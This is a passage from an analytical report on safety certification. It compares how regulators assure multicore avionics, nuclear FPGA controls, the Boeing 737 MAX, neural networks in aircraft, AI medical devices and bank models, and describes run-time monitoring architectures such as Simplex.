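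Leaving cores off probably makes an individual program safer, because a core that is off cannot delay it. But it also means that some functions are never added, for lack of computing power. CMC's director of strategic technology mentioned extra redundancy as one possible use of the spare capacity. Developers can get some of that benefit without having to meet the ten objectives by running the same program on two cores in step and comparing the outputs. EASA exempts interactions between cores used this way, so a second core is easier to certify for checking the first than for adding speed.

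### Digital and analog controls in nuclear plants

A reactor's protection system shuts the reactor down when a sensor measurement passes a limit. One rule might be to shut down if at least two of four pressure sensors read too high. Older plants carry out such rules with analog circuits. A modern replacement can use a microprocessor running software, or a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip with a grid of logic blocks that an engineer configures after manufacture.

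The two-out-of-four rule is short, but a microprocessor needs much more software to run it. The processor executes instructions one after another, and an operating system usually allocates processor time and memory among tasks. A reviewer has to consider whether any of that extra software could delay or corrupt the shutdown signal. On an FPGA, the rule becomes a small dedicated circuit that runs alongside other circuits without sharing processor time. Burzynski (2022), in *Hardware Description Language (HDL) Programmed Device (HPD) Technology in Nuclear Power Plants*, writes that the complexity of such a design depends only on the function it performs, and that the design eliminates a class of failures that occur in running programs.

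Ranta (2012), in *The current state of FPGA technology in the nuclear domain*, compares the options by their complexity, which includes any part that does not perform the safety function but cannot be shown to be independent of it. By this measure conventional hardware is the simplest, an FPGA with plain logic comes close to it, and a microprocessor is the most complex. Building a processor with an operating system on an FPGA loses most of the FPGA's advantage in simplicity. FPGA design also resembles programming, with software tools that turn a written description into a circuit. Ranta warns that these tools can create "an illusion of simplicity" by making complicated behaviour easy to construct.

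Ranta reports that showing a regulator that software-based systems were safe had proved "difficult and laborious", and lists the hope of easier licensing among the reasons to use FPGAs instead. But when the French utility EDF replaced the rod controls in 34 reactors, its supplier, Rolls-Royce, chose FPGAs mainly because they respond fast and are less likely to become obsolete. Engineers on the French project also configured FPGAs to imitate the Motorola 6800, a microprocessor from the 1970s, so that they could keep the original program logic, which should reduce verification work.

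The hope of easier licensing was only partly met. In 2009 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licensed an FPGA system at Wolf Creek, in Kansas, that passes commands to steam and feedwater valves. It takes no sensor measurements and does not decide when to act. According to Ranta, this simplicity played a significant role in its approval, as did the fact that it replaced an existing system. The approval therefore reflects the system's modest job as much as its chip. According to Burzynski, regulators had no guidance for FPGAs when they first appeared in nuclear plants, around 2006, and treated them like software. By 2022 the NRC had approved six FPGA platforms for safety use.

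The main difficulty is common-cause failure. A plant may have four identical protection channels so that the failure of one does no harm, but a design mistake is present in all four and can disable them together. The NRC accepts either of two design features as enough to remove this concern. One is sufficient diversity, and NuScale, a reactor developer, obtained approval for a design that alternates two kinds of FPGA across its channels. The other is enough simplicity for engineers to test every combination of inputs and every sequence of internal states.

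The second option, exhaustive testing, is much more practical for simple functions. A circuit with 20 on-off inputs and no memory has about a million input combinations, which a tester can check in under 20 minutes at a thousand per second. With 40 inputs, the same tester would need about 35 years. Areva, a French reactor supplier, used exhaustive testing for a module that selects which of several commands a piece of equipment should follow, and the NRC accepted it in 2011.

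British rules give FPGAs less of an advantage. The UK regulator accepts a claim of no better than one failure in 10,000 demands for a single computer-based safety system whose failure could cause a large release of radioactive material. If the plant needs higher reliability, the regulator expects a second system built from simple hardware, and it does not automatically accept that an FPGA differs enough from a microprocessor to count as independent. A designer could therefore satisfy the NRC with diversity inside the FPGA system and still have to add a separate backup for Britain. Burzynski notes that avoiding such a backup saves the cost of maintaining and testing it over the life of the plant.

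US nuclear operators mostly avoided large conversions from analog to digital controls. In January 2026 the NRC (2026) approved a digital retrofit of both reactors at Limerick, in Pennsylvania, and noted that much of the operating fleet still relies on analog controls. Other plants had made limited digital upgrades, but Limerick is the first operating US plant allowed to replace several analog safety systems with a single digital one.

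Constellation (2026), the owner, puts the project at $167 million, or about $84 million per reactor. This covers the whole modernisation, including new control rooms, not just assurance. Constellation plans to install the control rooms during refuelling shutdowns, and the US Department of Energy is supporting the project. The reactors entered service in 1986 and 1990, and World Nuclear News' *US NRC approves Limerick digital retrofit project* gives their licence end dates as 2044 and 2049. Constellation therefore has about two decades to recover its money. An operator with a plant close to retirement might reject the same project even if approval were free.

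The evidence that licensing costs kept American reactors analog is suggestive at best. Burzynski, writing for the industry's trade association, calls reviews of common-cause failure in digital components "labour intensive, lengthy, expensive". But operators can keep working analog controls by doing nothing, while converting them costs money and disrupts the plant whatever the regulator requires. Other countries' experience shows that the technology itself was not the obstacle. Ukraine modernised the protection systems of 15 reactors with FPGAs. EDF could spread the one-time cost of its rod-control design over 34 reactors, whereas the Limerick plant has only two reactors.

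It is also unclear whether keeping analog controls has made American plants less safe. Analog circuits are fairly easy to analyse, but their settings drift with age and spare parts are getting scarce. In France, faults in the old rod controls led to lost production, not an accident. There is a better case that FPGAs improve safety, because they remove software that could fail and has no part in shutting down the reactor. That case is based on their design, and there are too few serious reactor accidents to test it statistically.

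### The Boeing 737 MAX

Crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated, and in September 2020 its Democratic majority staff published the *Final Committee Report* on the aeroplane's design, development and certification. The report shows how the rules for changed designs and for pilot training gave Boeing an incentive to have a new aeroplane treated as a version of an old one.

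A manufacturer needs a type certificate, the FAA's formal approval of an aeroplane's design. For a new version of an existing model, it can usually ask the FAA to amend the old certificate. Under the changed-product rule, the amended design must meet the latest safety requirements, with broad exceptions. The manufacturer can keep to earlier requirements if the change is not significant, for parts of the aeroplane that the change doesn't affect, or where meeting the latest requirement would add little to safety or be impractical. In the FAA's guidance, "impractical" means that the cost is out of proportion to the benefit.

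This arrangement makes sense for a single aeroplane, since redesigning a door that has worked for decades just to meet new rules could be expensive and introduce mistakes. Over several generations, though, it gives the manufacturer a reason to leave old parts alone, because changing one may bring it under newer and more expensive requirements.

Crew alerts on the 737 MAX are an example. In 2010 the FAA tightened its requirements for how airliners present warnings to pilots. Boeing's other current airliners had a central system that displayed alerts in order of urgency, but the 737 had a collection of older lights and sounds. Boeing argued that full compliance would be impractical, and the FAA granted an exception in 2014. *The Seattle Times* reported in 2019 that Boeing had estimated the cost of compliance at more than $10 billion, including pilot training. In both MAX accidents, the crews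 faced several alerts at once while trying to work out why the nose kept dropping.

Training gave Boeing a second reason to avoid visible changes. The FAA treats all versions of the 737 as one type for pilot licensing, and an FAA board decides how much extra instruction pilots need for each new version. Boeing wanted pilots of the previous version to need only a short computer course, with no simulator time. According to the House report, Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines in 2011 a discount of $1 million per aeroplane if the FAA required simulator training. Although training is not strictly assurance, it created the same incentive to keep the new design close to the old one, because greater differences would cost more.

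However, the MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing mounted them further forward and higher because the 737 sits low to the ground. In some steep manoeuvres this tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which moved the horizontal tail to bring the nose down, so that the aeroplane would handle as the rules required and much as earlier 737s did. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On both flights that sensor gave false readings, and the software repeatedly pushed the nose down.

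The House investigators found documents that link these decisions to approval costs. According to minutes of a 2013 Boeing meeting, presenting MCAS as a new function could increase the certification and training work, and participants discussed describing it as part of an existing system. In 2016 Boeing asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. A Boeing engineer later alleged in an internal complaint that managers had rejected a backup system for measuring airspeed, partly because of its possible effect on training. He thought the system might have helped prevent the accidents. If he is right, Boeing gave up a safety feature partly for the kind of reason the cost model predicts.

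Competition is the main alternative explanation for Boeing's decision to keep the 737. Airbus had announced a more efficient version of its A320 in December 2010, and airlines were ordering it in large numbers. A new aircraft would have taken Boeing years longer and cost billions more to develop, even without counting certification. Airlines with large 737 fleets also wanted to keep using the same spare parts and pilots. Boeing would probably have had good reason to update the 737 in 2011 even under much stricter rules for changed products.

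Certification costs explain the later design decisions better, but not all of them. The MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, and no rule for changed products prevented Boeing from making MCAS compare them, as it did when it corrected the design after the crashes. Boeing also misjudged the danger. It classed an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as major, two steps below catastrophic, and assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic. In a 2021 settlement with the Department of Justice, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A manufacturer could make the same mistakes with a new aeroplane. The House report also cites production pressure and weak FAA oversight as causes.

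The old certificate still mattered because it made the changes easier to examine separately. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of regulators from the United States and nine other jurisdictions, recommended in 2019 that the FAA assess each change for its effect on the whole aeroplane. For the pilots, MCAS was a new system that could repeatedly override their inputs and that they had not been told about, although it might look like a minor adjustment to the tail controls when considered alone.

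The cost of changing the old design also affected the law that Congress passed after the crashes. In December 2020 Congress barred the FAA from certifying airliners without a modern alerting system, starting two years later. As the deadline approached, Boeing had not finished certifying two more versions of the MAX, and its chief executive said in 2022 that the company might cancel the larger one. Congress lifted the deadline that December, which again let Boeing keep the old alerting system. In return, it required Boeing to give the MAX fleet an additional check on the sensor readings and a way for pilots to silence false stall warnings, which provided some of the protection that the original exception had lacked.

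### When did the cheaper choice improve safety?

Single-core operation and plain-logic FPGAs are the two cases in which a simpler design plausibly improved safety. In both, engineers needed less evidence because they removed something that could go wrong. The 737 MAX is the clearest case in which keeping an old design reduced safety, because Boeing retained the outdated alerts and gave pilots less information than they needed. Analog reactor controls fall between these cases. They may well have cost operators money, but nothing comparable to the MAX crashes has been traced to them.

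The rules also favour different kinds of design. EASA's multicore objectives do not apply to a chip with no more than one active core, but they apply once the developer turns on a second, because the cores can then interfere with each other. The exceptions for changed products depend on how much of the old design the manufacturer keeps, and the training rules depend on how similar the new version is for pilots. Boeing could benefit from both while adding software that made the aeroplane more complicated.

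## Where have learned components been kept out, and where have they been let in?

Developers can certify software that uses several processor cores at aviation's highest assurance level, but in Europe they cannot yet certify a neural network at that level. American hospitals can buy more than a thousand devices that use AI. Banks use machine learning to decide who gets a loan but rarely to calculate how much capital they must hold. Regulators have banned very few of these uses outright, and learned components are also scarce in places where the rules allow them.

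### European and American aviation policy

EASA's March 2024 concept paper, which is guidance and not law, says the regulator will initially accept only applications whose learned parts contain nothing at level A or B. On an airliner, those levels cover software whose failure could be catastrophic or could seriously injure some of the people on board. Air traffic control software has an equivalent limit.

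EASA's reasons are that there is little operational experience with its new guidance and that some of the hardest objectives at the top levels have no accepted method of compliance yet. These reasons apply to supervised learning, in which a network trains on examples labelled with the right answers. The methods for unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, are even less mature, and EASA initially accepts only level D for it.

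The paper also requires that the model be frozen when EASA approves it, so it can't go on learning in service, and that a person be able to oversee and override it. EASA also tells applicants not to reduce the assurance level of any item inside the learned part. In conventional avionics, an architect can sometimes assign an item a lower level because an independent item backs it up, so this restriction removes one of the usual ways to reduce the cost of evidence.

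The line between levels C and B falls roughly where testing becomes impractical. Guidance for airliners allows a major failure, the kind associated with level C, about once in 100,000 flight hours. By the 3/p formula, showing that rate with 95% confidence takes 300,000 hours without a failure. A hundred airliners flying 3,000 hours a year could log those hours in one year. A hazardous failure, the kind associated with level B, may occur about once in 10 million hours, and the same fleet would need a century to log enough hours to show that rate. EASA does not give this calculation as its reason, but it helps explain why a regulator might find evidence for a level C network believable and evidence for a level B network impractical to collect.

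According to the concept paper, most industry proposals to EASA use machine learning, but aviation's safety standards are pushing some applicants back towards knowledge-based AI, which reasons from explicit facts and rules. EASA names no applicants or products, so the size of this shift is unknown.

The FAA has reached a similar position without writing general rules for learned components. Instead, it agrees with each applicant on the evidence in a document called an issue paper. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the agency wants to begin with static models in narrow, low-criticality jobs and expand as confidence grows.

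### The missing standard

Developers of conventional avionics can follow DO-178C, knowing that American and European regulators will accept it. SAE International and EUROCAE, the American and European standards bodies, set up a joint committee in 2019 to write a comparable standard for machine learning, ED-324/ARP6983. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) said in *ARP6983 / ED-324*, slides for an August 2025 FAA meeting, that developers cannot use the draft if the hazard analysis requires an assurance level above C. The first version will cover only supervised models that do not change in operation.

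The committee has struggled to finish the standard. Its first American ballot, in April 2025, drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee missed its June 2026 target. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists ED-324 as a draft, with the committee's next meeting on 7 December 2026 and a target publication date of 31 December. Reports explaining the standard and illustrating it with use cases are due in mid-2027.

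The committee, which includes regulators, has not agreed on any initial guidance for levels A and B. The draft concentrates on how developers collect data and train the model, but Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA would prefer more emphasis on measuring the finished model, for example its expected error and how much its output changes when an input changes slightly. If the two regulators end up requiring different evidence, a manufacturer would have to certify the same network twice, and the three engineers think the extra cost would probably rule the technology out. They have an interest in this argument because their employers would pay that cost, but they are also the people who would decide whether to use the technology.

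European law is also unfinished. EASA published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025. Comments closed in March 2026, and Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that EASA had not yet responded to them. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular parts of aviation. EASA (2026) also released a proposed third issue of its concept paper in June. It extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and to operations with no person present.

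The proposed issue may also relax the rule on assurance levels. A personal blog, mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), describes a one-level reduction for systems shown to make flying safer overall, though never for the most catastrophic failures. This reduction would address a problem the FAA met with displays in small aeroplanes, where the cost of approval kept safety equipment out of the cockpit.

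### The first learned components on aircraft

Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, chose a low-stakes function for its first neural network. The function, Recommended Cruise Level, suggests an efficient altitude to the pilot, who can ignore it. A conventional program can calculate the same answer, but a compact network approximates it with far less computing. A poor suggestion wastes some fuel, so the function needed only level D assurance.

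Collins chose the function for that reason. It sent the FAA a paper describing the network, its operating conditions, its training data and process, and its test results against the requirements. The two sides then agreed on what evidence would satisfy the existing regulations, and the FAA recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper that covers several kinds of equipment. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, stress that the network was not exempted from any of the normal requirements for its level. The agreement settles how to show compliance but does not approve the function for installation on an aircraft.

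In November 2024, Luettig, Akhiat and Daw wrote in *ML meets aerospace* that commercial aircraft contained no AI components, even in their entertainment systems. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA's first formal approvals by the end of 2025. Dubois wrote in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* that the first might be for a runway-overrun alert, followed by one for a system that detects other aircraft.

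An approval that fits this forecast came in July 2026. Embraer, the Brazilian aircraft maker, has a system that warns pilots when a landing aircraft may not stop before the end of the runway. Brazil's regulator, ANAC, wrote a special condition for the system because it uses neural networks. ANAC describes the networks as frozen and the system as limited to warnings. Asian Aviation's *Embraer E2 jets win EASA certification for ROAAS safety tech* (2026) reported that EASA had certified the system for Embraer's E2 jets, following ANAC. Neither that report nor AIN's *Runway Overrun System Approved for Embraer's E2 Airliner by EASA* (2026) mentions neural networks, and AIN refers only to "predictive algorithms". This was therefore probably, but not certainly, EASA's first approval of a learned component on an airliner.

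Collins and Embraer both used small, fixed networks that advise a pilot, and both wanted to save computing power. ANAC says Embraer's networks allow fast calculation with little memory. Developers are still proposing systems of this kind. In September 2026 EASA showed ten finalists, chosen from 50 entries, in a competition for aviation AI. One was a cockpit assistant that helps crews compare options, and Ryan quotes its maker as saying, "The pilot remains the decision-maker."

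Learned components can also enter aviation through engineering tools that are not part of the aircraft. EASA (2026) told a conference of Asia-Pacific regulators that a tool may need no qualification if people fully and independently verify its output. On that basis, an engineer could use an unassured AI tool to draft a compliance document, as long as someone checks every line.

The jobs that learned components are permitted to do are often not the valuable ones. Luettig and colleagues reviewed 70 papers on AI in aerospace and found a cluster of computer-vision uses that were both complex and critical. They call simple, low-criticality uses the "low-hanging fruit", but warn that developers should weigh the business value of these uses, since certification adds cost to them too. Their test case, a network that identifies which lamp is plugged into a socket, shows how much the safety risk depends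 on the job. Failing to detect any lamps has no safety effect in the ordinary cabin lighting but is hazardous in the emergency lighting.

### ACAS X: tables and the networks that imitate them

Collision-avoidance systems warn pilots of other aircraft and tell them to climb or descend. The current one, TCAS II, follows rules that experts wrote by hand, which have become hard to modify. The FAA sponsored a successor, ACAS X, whose logic a computer works out in advance.

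Engineers describe an encounter by a few quantities, including the difference in altitude, the two climb rates, the time until the aircraft are close and the last advice given. They also write a model of how each aircraft is likely to move. The computer then works backwards from the moment of closest approach and calculates a cost for every piece of advice in every situation:

cost(situation, advice) = immediate cost + Σ P(next situation) × lowest cost in the next situation

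The sum covers everything that might happen next, and the probabilities depend on the advice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a near-collision costs 10,000 and an alert costs 10. If silence leaves a 0.05% chance of a near-collision, its expected cost is 5, less than the cost of an alert, so the system stays silent. If silence leaves a 1% chance and an alert reduces it to 0.1%, the expected cost is 100 with silence and 20 with the alert, including the 10 for the alert itself, so the system alerts. The results go into a table, and in flight the computer looks up the nearest entries and picks the advice with the lowest expected cost.

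ACAS X is not a learned component, because its table comes from a model that engineers wrote and not from training data. Certifiers can treat the table as data and the short program that reads it as ordinary software. In 2018 the American standards body RTCA published a standard for the airliner version.

ACAS Xu, the version for drones, ran into a hardware limit because an early prototype's table took more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified avionics. Julian, Lopez, Brush and colleagues (2016), in *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, trained neural networks to reproduce the table. A later set of 45 networks, each with 300 neurons, needed less than 3 megabytes in total. This is close to the best case for a learned component, because the networks are tiny and have only five inputs, and the table contains the desired answer at every one of its points.

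Katz and colleagues, whose *Reluplex* paper contains the NP-completeness result, tested their verification tool on these networks. One property they checked was that the network never reports that the way is clear when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The tool proved this for all 42 networks to which the property applied. On other properties, it found violations or ran out of time for some networks.

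Such proofs cover one decision at a time, but a collision results from a sequence of decisions. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) analysed whole encounters and found some that ended in a collision, even under generous assumptions, including perfect sensors, instant obedience to the advice and an intruder that flies in a straight line. A developer could therefore have had a strong set of proofs about these networks and still had an unsafe system. The networks were an early research prototype that never entered service, and RTCA's 2020 standard for ACAS Xu specifies tables.

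### What IEC 61508 says about AI

IEC 61508 advises against using AI for fault correction above SIL 1, though writers on industrial safety often say that it forbids AI above that level. Part 3 of the 2010 edition lists "Artificial intelligence – fault correction" in a table of techniques for designing software architecture. The table makes no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1 and marks it "NR" at SIL 2, 3 and 4, which the standard defines as "positively not recommended for this safety integrity level". A developer who uses an NR technique anyway must explain why and get the assessor's agreement.

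The entry covers AI that predicts or corrects faults in a running system. Part 7 of the standard, which explains each technique, describes this one in terms of rules derived from the specification and checked against it, like those in 1980s expert systems. A neural network that detects a person near a machine does not correct faults, so the entry does not clearly apply to it.

Such a network is still hard to certify, and most of the difficulty would remain if the entry were deleted. The rest of Part 3 calls for requirements, a design that people can review, and tests traced to both. A learned component fails to meet these expectations for the same reasons it fails to meet DO-178C's.

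The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publishes the standard, was still preparing a third edition in 2025. In January 2024, ISO and the IEC published a separate technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, which sorts AI technology by whether developers can apply existing safety standards to it, can apply them only with additional methods, or have no known way to show that it is safe enough. The report is informative only, so nobody can certify a product to it.

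### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a list of the AI-enabled medical devices it has authorised. The list had about 1,250 entries by July 2025. Around three-quarters were for radiology, such as software that marks a possible bleed on a brain scan.

About 97% of the AI medical devices reached the market through a procedure called 510(k), in which the maker shows that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, usually without a new clinical trial. Like the amended type certificate that Boeing used for the 737 MAX, 510(k) lets a new product rely partly on the acceptance of an older one. In *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices and their 510(k) predicate networks*, Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger (2023) traced these chains of equivalence and found that more than a third of the AI devices descended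 from devices that contained no AI.

The 510(k) procedure is much cheaper than full premarket approval, which high-risk devices need. In fiscal year 2025 the FDA's standard fee was $24,335 for a 510(k) application and $540,783 for premarket approval. The evidence often costs far more than the fee, and it also differs between the two routes. *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu, Wu, Daneshjou and colleagues, 2021) examined 130 authorised devices and found that the makers of 126 had reported only retrospective studies, which run the software on data collected earlier. The 97% means that makers have mostly built AI products that fit an inexpensive existing category. It does not mean that the FDA gives AI special treatment, because most conventional devices of moderate risk also use the 510(k) route.

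Some devices are allowed to do more without human review. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes and gives a result without a specialist's review. The company had no equivalent device to cite, so it ran a trial at ten primary-care sites. Abràmoff, Lavin, Birch and colleagues (2018) reported that the system detected about 87% of the patients who had the condition and correctly cleared about 91% of those who did not.

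A system that misses one case in eight would be unacceptable in a flight-control computer, but it can still be worth having in a clinic, because many people with diabetes do not get their eyes examined at all. This lower target also makes the evidence practical to collect. The trial needed 900 participants, about 200 of whom had the condition, whereas a claim of one miss in 10,000 would need 30,000 cases.

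Medicine, like aviation, prefers fixed models. The FDA noted in 2019 that the AI devices it had authorised typically used "locked" algorithms, which give the same output whenever they receive the same input. A maker that retrains its model may need a new application if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. In December 2022, Congress created an alternative called the predetermined change control plan, in which the maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what risks they carry. If the FDA approves the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again. The plan adds to the one-time cost of assurance but reduces the cost of re-assurance, which should help products that need frequent retraining.

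### Banks

A bank has to hold capital to absorb losses on its loans. Large banks can ask their supervisors for permission to calculate the amount with their own models, which estimate how likely each borrower is to default. A bank that underestimates the risk can hold less capital, so supervisors examine these models closely.

In its *Discussion Paper on Machine Learning for IRB Models* (2021), the European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes detailed rules for the EU's banks, reviewed how banks used machine learning. Within credit risk, banks used it most for approving and pricing loans, followed by monitoring borrowers. They avoided it for calculating capital, or used it there mostly in a supporting role, such as choosing variables for a conventional model or providing a second model to compare with the official one. The EBA reported that banks found the regulatory requirements challenging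 because complex models are harder to interpret and explain.

European law allows banks to use machine learning in capital models, but senior managers must have a general understanding of the rating system, and staff must combine the statistical model with human judgement. Banks also need their supervisor's permission before making a material change, so frequent retraining could mean frequent applications. In 2025 the European Central Bank added a section on machine learning to its guide for banks' internal models, under which a model's performance should justify its complexity.

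*Understanding the Performance of Machine Learning Models to Predict Credit Default* (Alonso and Carbó, 2021) compared methods on data from a large Spanish bank and estimated that a leading machine-learning method would reduce required capital by 12.4% to 17% compared with a simpler statistical one. This is a simulation for one bank, and a supervisor might not accept the lower capital figure. But if the estimate is roughly right, banks were forgoing a sizeable benefit.

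American regulators took a less detailed approach. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, that applied to all kinds of models, including those used for lending. They asked banks to check that each model was conceptually sound, monitor it in use and compare its predictions with outcomes. People independent of the developers were to do the checking, in more depth where a mistake would do more harm. In October 2025 the OCC told smaller banks that it did not require them to validate models every year, which reduces the recurring cost.

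### Is the obstacle cost, prohibition or technical weakness?

Prohibition does not seem to be the main obstacle, because learned components have been scarce even in some places where no prohibition applies. EASA's exclusion does not cover levels C and D, yet Luettig and colleagues found no AI components in commercial aircraft eight months after the concept paper appeared. Part of the reason is that avionics projects last for years. Banks give clearer evidence, since they avoided machine learning in capital models even though the law let them propose models that used it.

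EASA's limit on learned components at levels A and B does restrict applicants. But EASA justifies the limit by the lack of accepted evidence, and applicants would still need that evidence to meet the ordinary safety requirements if the limit were removed. In terms of the cost model, no amount of money currently buys acceptable evidence at those levels, so the net value of using a learned component there can't be positive.

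Most of the learned components in these cases do their jobs adequately, so they are not technically weak in that sense. Collins's network gives useful altitudes, and machine learning predicted defaults better than simpler methods in the Spanish data. The exception is the ACAS Xu prototype, whose networks copied the table well overall but still led to collisions in some encounters. Rare failures like these rule a component out when the tolerable rate is one in a billion hours, but they may hardly matter when the patient would otherwise not be examined at all.

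Assurance costs best explain whether learned components are used where evidence is obtainable, at the lower assurance levels of aviation and in banking. The closest thing to a controlled comparison is inside a single bank, where staff may use machine learning to approve a loan and a conventional model to calculate the capital for it. The borrowers and much of the data are the same, and the law doesn't ban machine learning for either purpose. But the capital model requires more explanation, and the bank needs a supervisor's permission to make material changes to it. The two tasks also differ. A loan officer mainly needs to rank applicants, while a capital model must estimate default rates that hold over many years, including recessions. A flexible model trained on a few good years may do that poorly.

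The medical figures also fit a cost explanation. AI devices are most common in radiology, where hospitals already store large numbers of digital images and makers can test software on them without recruiting new patients. But demand is also strong in radiology, which would have encouraged developers under any rules.

Nobody has published what it cost to assure Collins's network or Embraer's, or what the same functions would have cost to assure as conventional software. The argument that cost has shaped where learned components are used therefore depends on what engineers and banks say, and on where products appear. ED-324 should provide a better test. It will give developers a common method for levels C and D while leaving A and B closed. If the expense of working out acceptable evidence has been the main obstacle at levels C and D, approvals at those levels should rise within a few years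 of its publication.

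## How can a learned component be used when it cannot be fully assured?

A learned component can do its job well and still fail in rare cases that nobody finds in advance. Engineers can sometimes use it anyway by adding a run-time monitor, a simpler component that watches it and overrides it when a safety limit is near. They then need strong evidence for the monitor and for whatever takes over, but less for the learned component. How much this reduces the assurance work depends on how simple those other parts can be. A monitor that keeps a drone inside a boundary needs little more than the drone's position, while one that stops a car from hitting pedestrians must also detect them.

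### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind is Simplex, which Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described in a 2001 paper. It has a high-performance controller, a simple verified controller and a switch between them. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation written under Sha, describes it as a way to combine the safety of one algorithm with the features of another.

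*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with two sorting programs. One is fast but too complex to verify, and the other is slow but proved correct. The system runs the fast program first and allows it only to rearrange the items. It then checks in a single pass that the list is in order. If the list is wrong or late, the slow program sorts it instead, so the final list is always correct, however bad the fast program is.

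A steering command is harder to check than a sorted list, because several different commands may be reasonable. Simplex therefore checks whether the system could still recover after carrying out the command:

1. Engineers write down the system's limits, such as a maximum speed or a minimum distance from an obstacle.
2. They build a simple controller and work out from which states it can always bring the system back to safety without breaking a limit. These states form the recovery region.
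3. In operation, the high-performance controller, which may be a neural network, proposes a command.
4. The switch predicts the state that the command would lead to. If that state is inside the recovery region, the command goes through, even if nobody can tell whether it is a good one.
5. If the command might take the system outside the region, the switch rejects it and the simple controller takes over.

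The switch has to act well before the system reaches a limit. Foo, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on Sha's 2001 paper, compares waiting for the limit with braking just before a car hits a wall. A car travelling at speed v that can brake at a rate a, and whose monitor takes up to t seconds to react, is recoverable only while

distance to the wall > v²/2a + vt

At 20 metres per second, with a delay of 0.1 seconds and braking at 5 metres per second squared, the car travels 2 metres before the brakes act and another 40 metres while braking. The switch must therefore intervene at 42 metres. At half the speed, it can intervene as late as 11 metres.

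For systems with more than two or three changing quantities, engineers use a more general method based on a Lyapunov function. This function assigns each state a number that keeps falling under the simple controller, much as a ball rolling in a bowl loses energy. A system that starts below a certain value therefore stays below it and settles at its target. In Sha's method, the states below that value form an ellipsoid, and engineers calculate the largest one that fits inside the limits because a larger ellipsoid gives the high-performance controller more freedom. Engineers often lack a precise model of a chemical plant, so they may have to find the region by experiment, which provides weaker evidence than a proof.

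Sha's main example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is complex and was new, while its backup uses control laws from the 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller is supposed to keep the aircraft within the range that the backup can handle. Sha also describes a flight guidance system that sends commands to a level A autopilot but is itself certified only to level C because of its complexity.

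For this to work, faults in the complex part must not be able to corrupt the simple controller or the switch, for instance by overwriting their memory. The simple controller must also run on time and keep working under every fault the engineers have considered. These requirements limit what can go wrong, but they also add parts to build and certify.

### An aviation standard for run-time assurance

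The standards body ASTM International applies the idea to aircraft in *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021), which it wrote with drones in mind. The standard offers run-time assurance as an alternative to "design-time assurance", in which developers produce the evidence for a function before it flies, as under DO-178C. The monitored function could be a neural network or a car part whose source code the aircraft maker cannot obtain.

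*ASTM F3269*, a paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues written while the standard was under revision, describes the architecture. An input manager checks incoming data for consistency. If a safety monitor detects misbehaviour by the monitored function, a switch hands control to a recovery function. All four parts must meet the assurance level that the monitored function would otherwise have needed, which is level A if that function is critical enough.

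The monitor can sometimes check what the whole system does instead of checking the complex function itself. A cargo drone designed by the German Aerospace Center uses a geofence, a boundary drawn on a map. If the drone crosses it, the monitor ends the flight before the drone can reach a populated area. The monitor responds the same way whether the cause was a bad network, a broken sensor or the wind.

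Engineers must also show that, in every condition where the complex function will operate, a monitor can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function can keep the aircraft safe. Where either is missing, they must add it or forbid operation in that condition. For example, if a neural network can fly a drone in winds of 35 knots but the recovery function is safe only up to 20, the drone may fly only in winds up to 20 knots.

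ASTM expects run-time assurance to reduce cost and delay, particularly after the first certification, because developers can update the complex function with few changes to the approval. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each retraining of a learned component costs 10 to re-assure without a monitor and 2 with one. If the monitor and recovery function cost 30 to build and certify, the total savings exceed that cost at the fourth update. ASTM gives no figures for actual savings. The saving on updates also depends on the safety argument. If the argument relies on the component failing only once in 10,000 hours, a retrained version that fails ten times as often can make the whole system about ten times as dangerous, so someone has to check the failure rate after each retraining.

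### Splitting safety levels between parts

The carmakers' standard, ISO 26262, permits these splits of a safety requirement between two redundant parts:

| Original level | Permitted splits (QM = ordinary quality management) |
|---|---|
| D (strictest) | D + QM, C + A, B + B |
| C | C + QM, B + A |
| B | B + QM, A + A |
| A | A + QM |

If QM counts as 0, A as 1 and so on up to D as 4, the two parts always add up to the original level. The sum is a way to remember the table, not a calculation of risk. Each part must be able to meet the safety requirement without the other, and the architect must show that they are sufficiently independent, because a shared sensor, power supply or design mistake could disable both. Work on integrating the parts stays at the original level.

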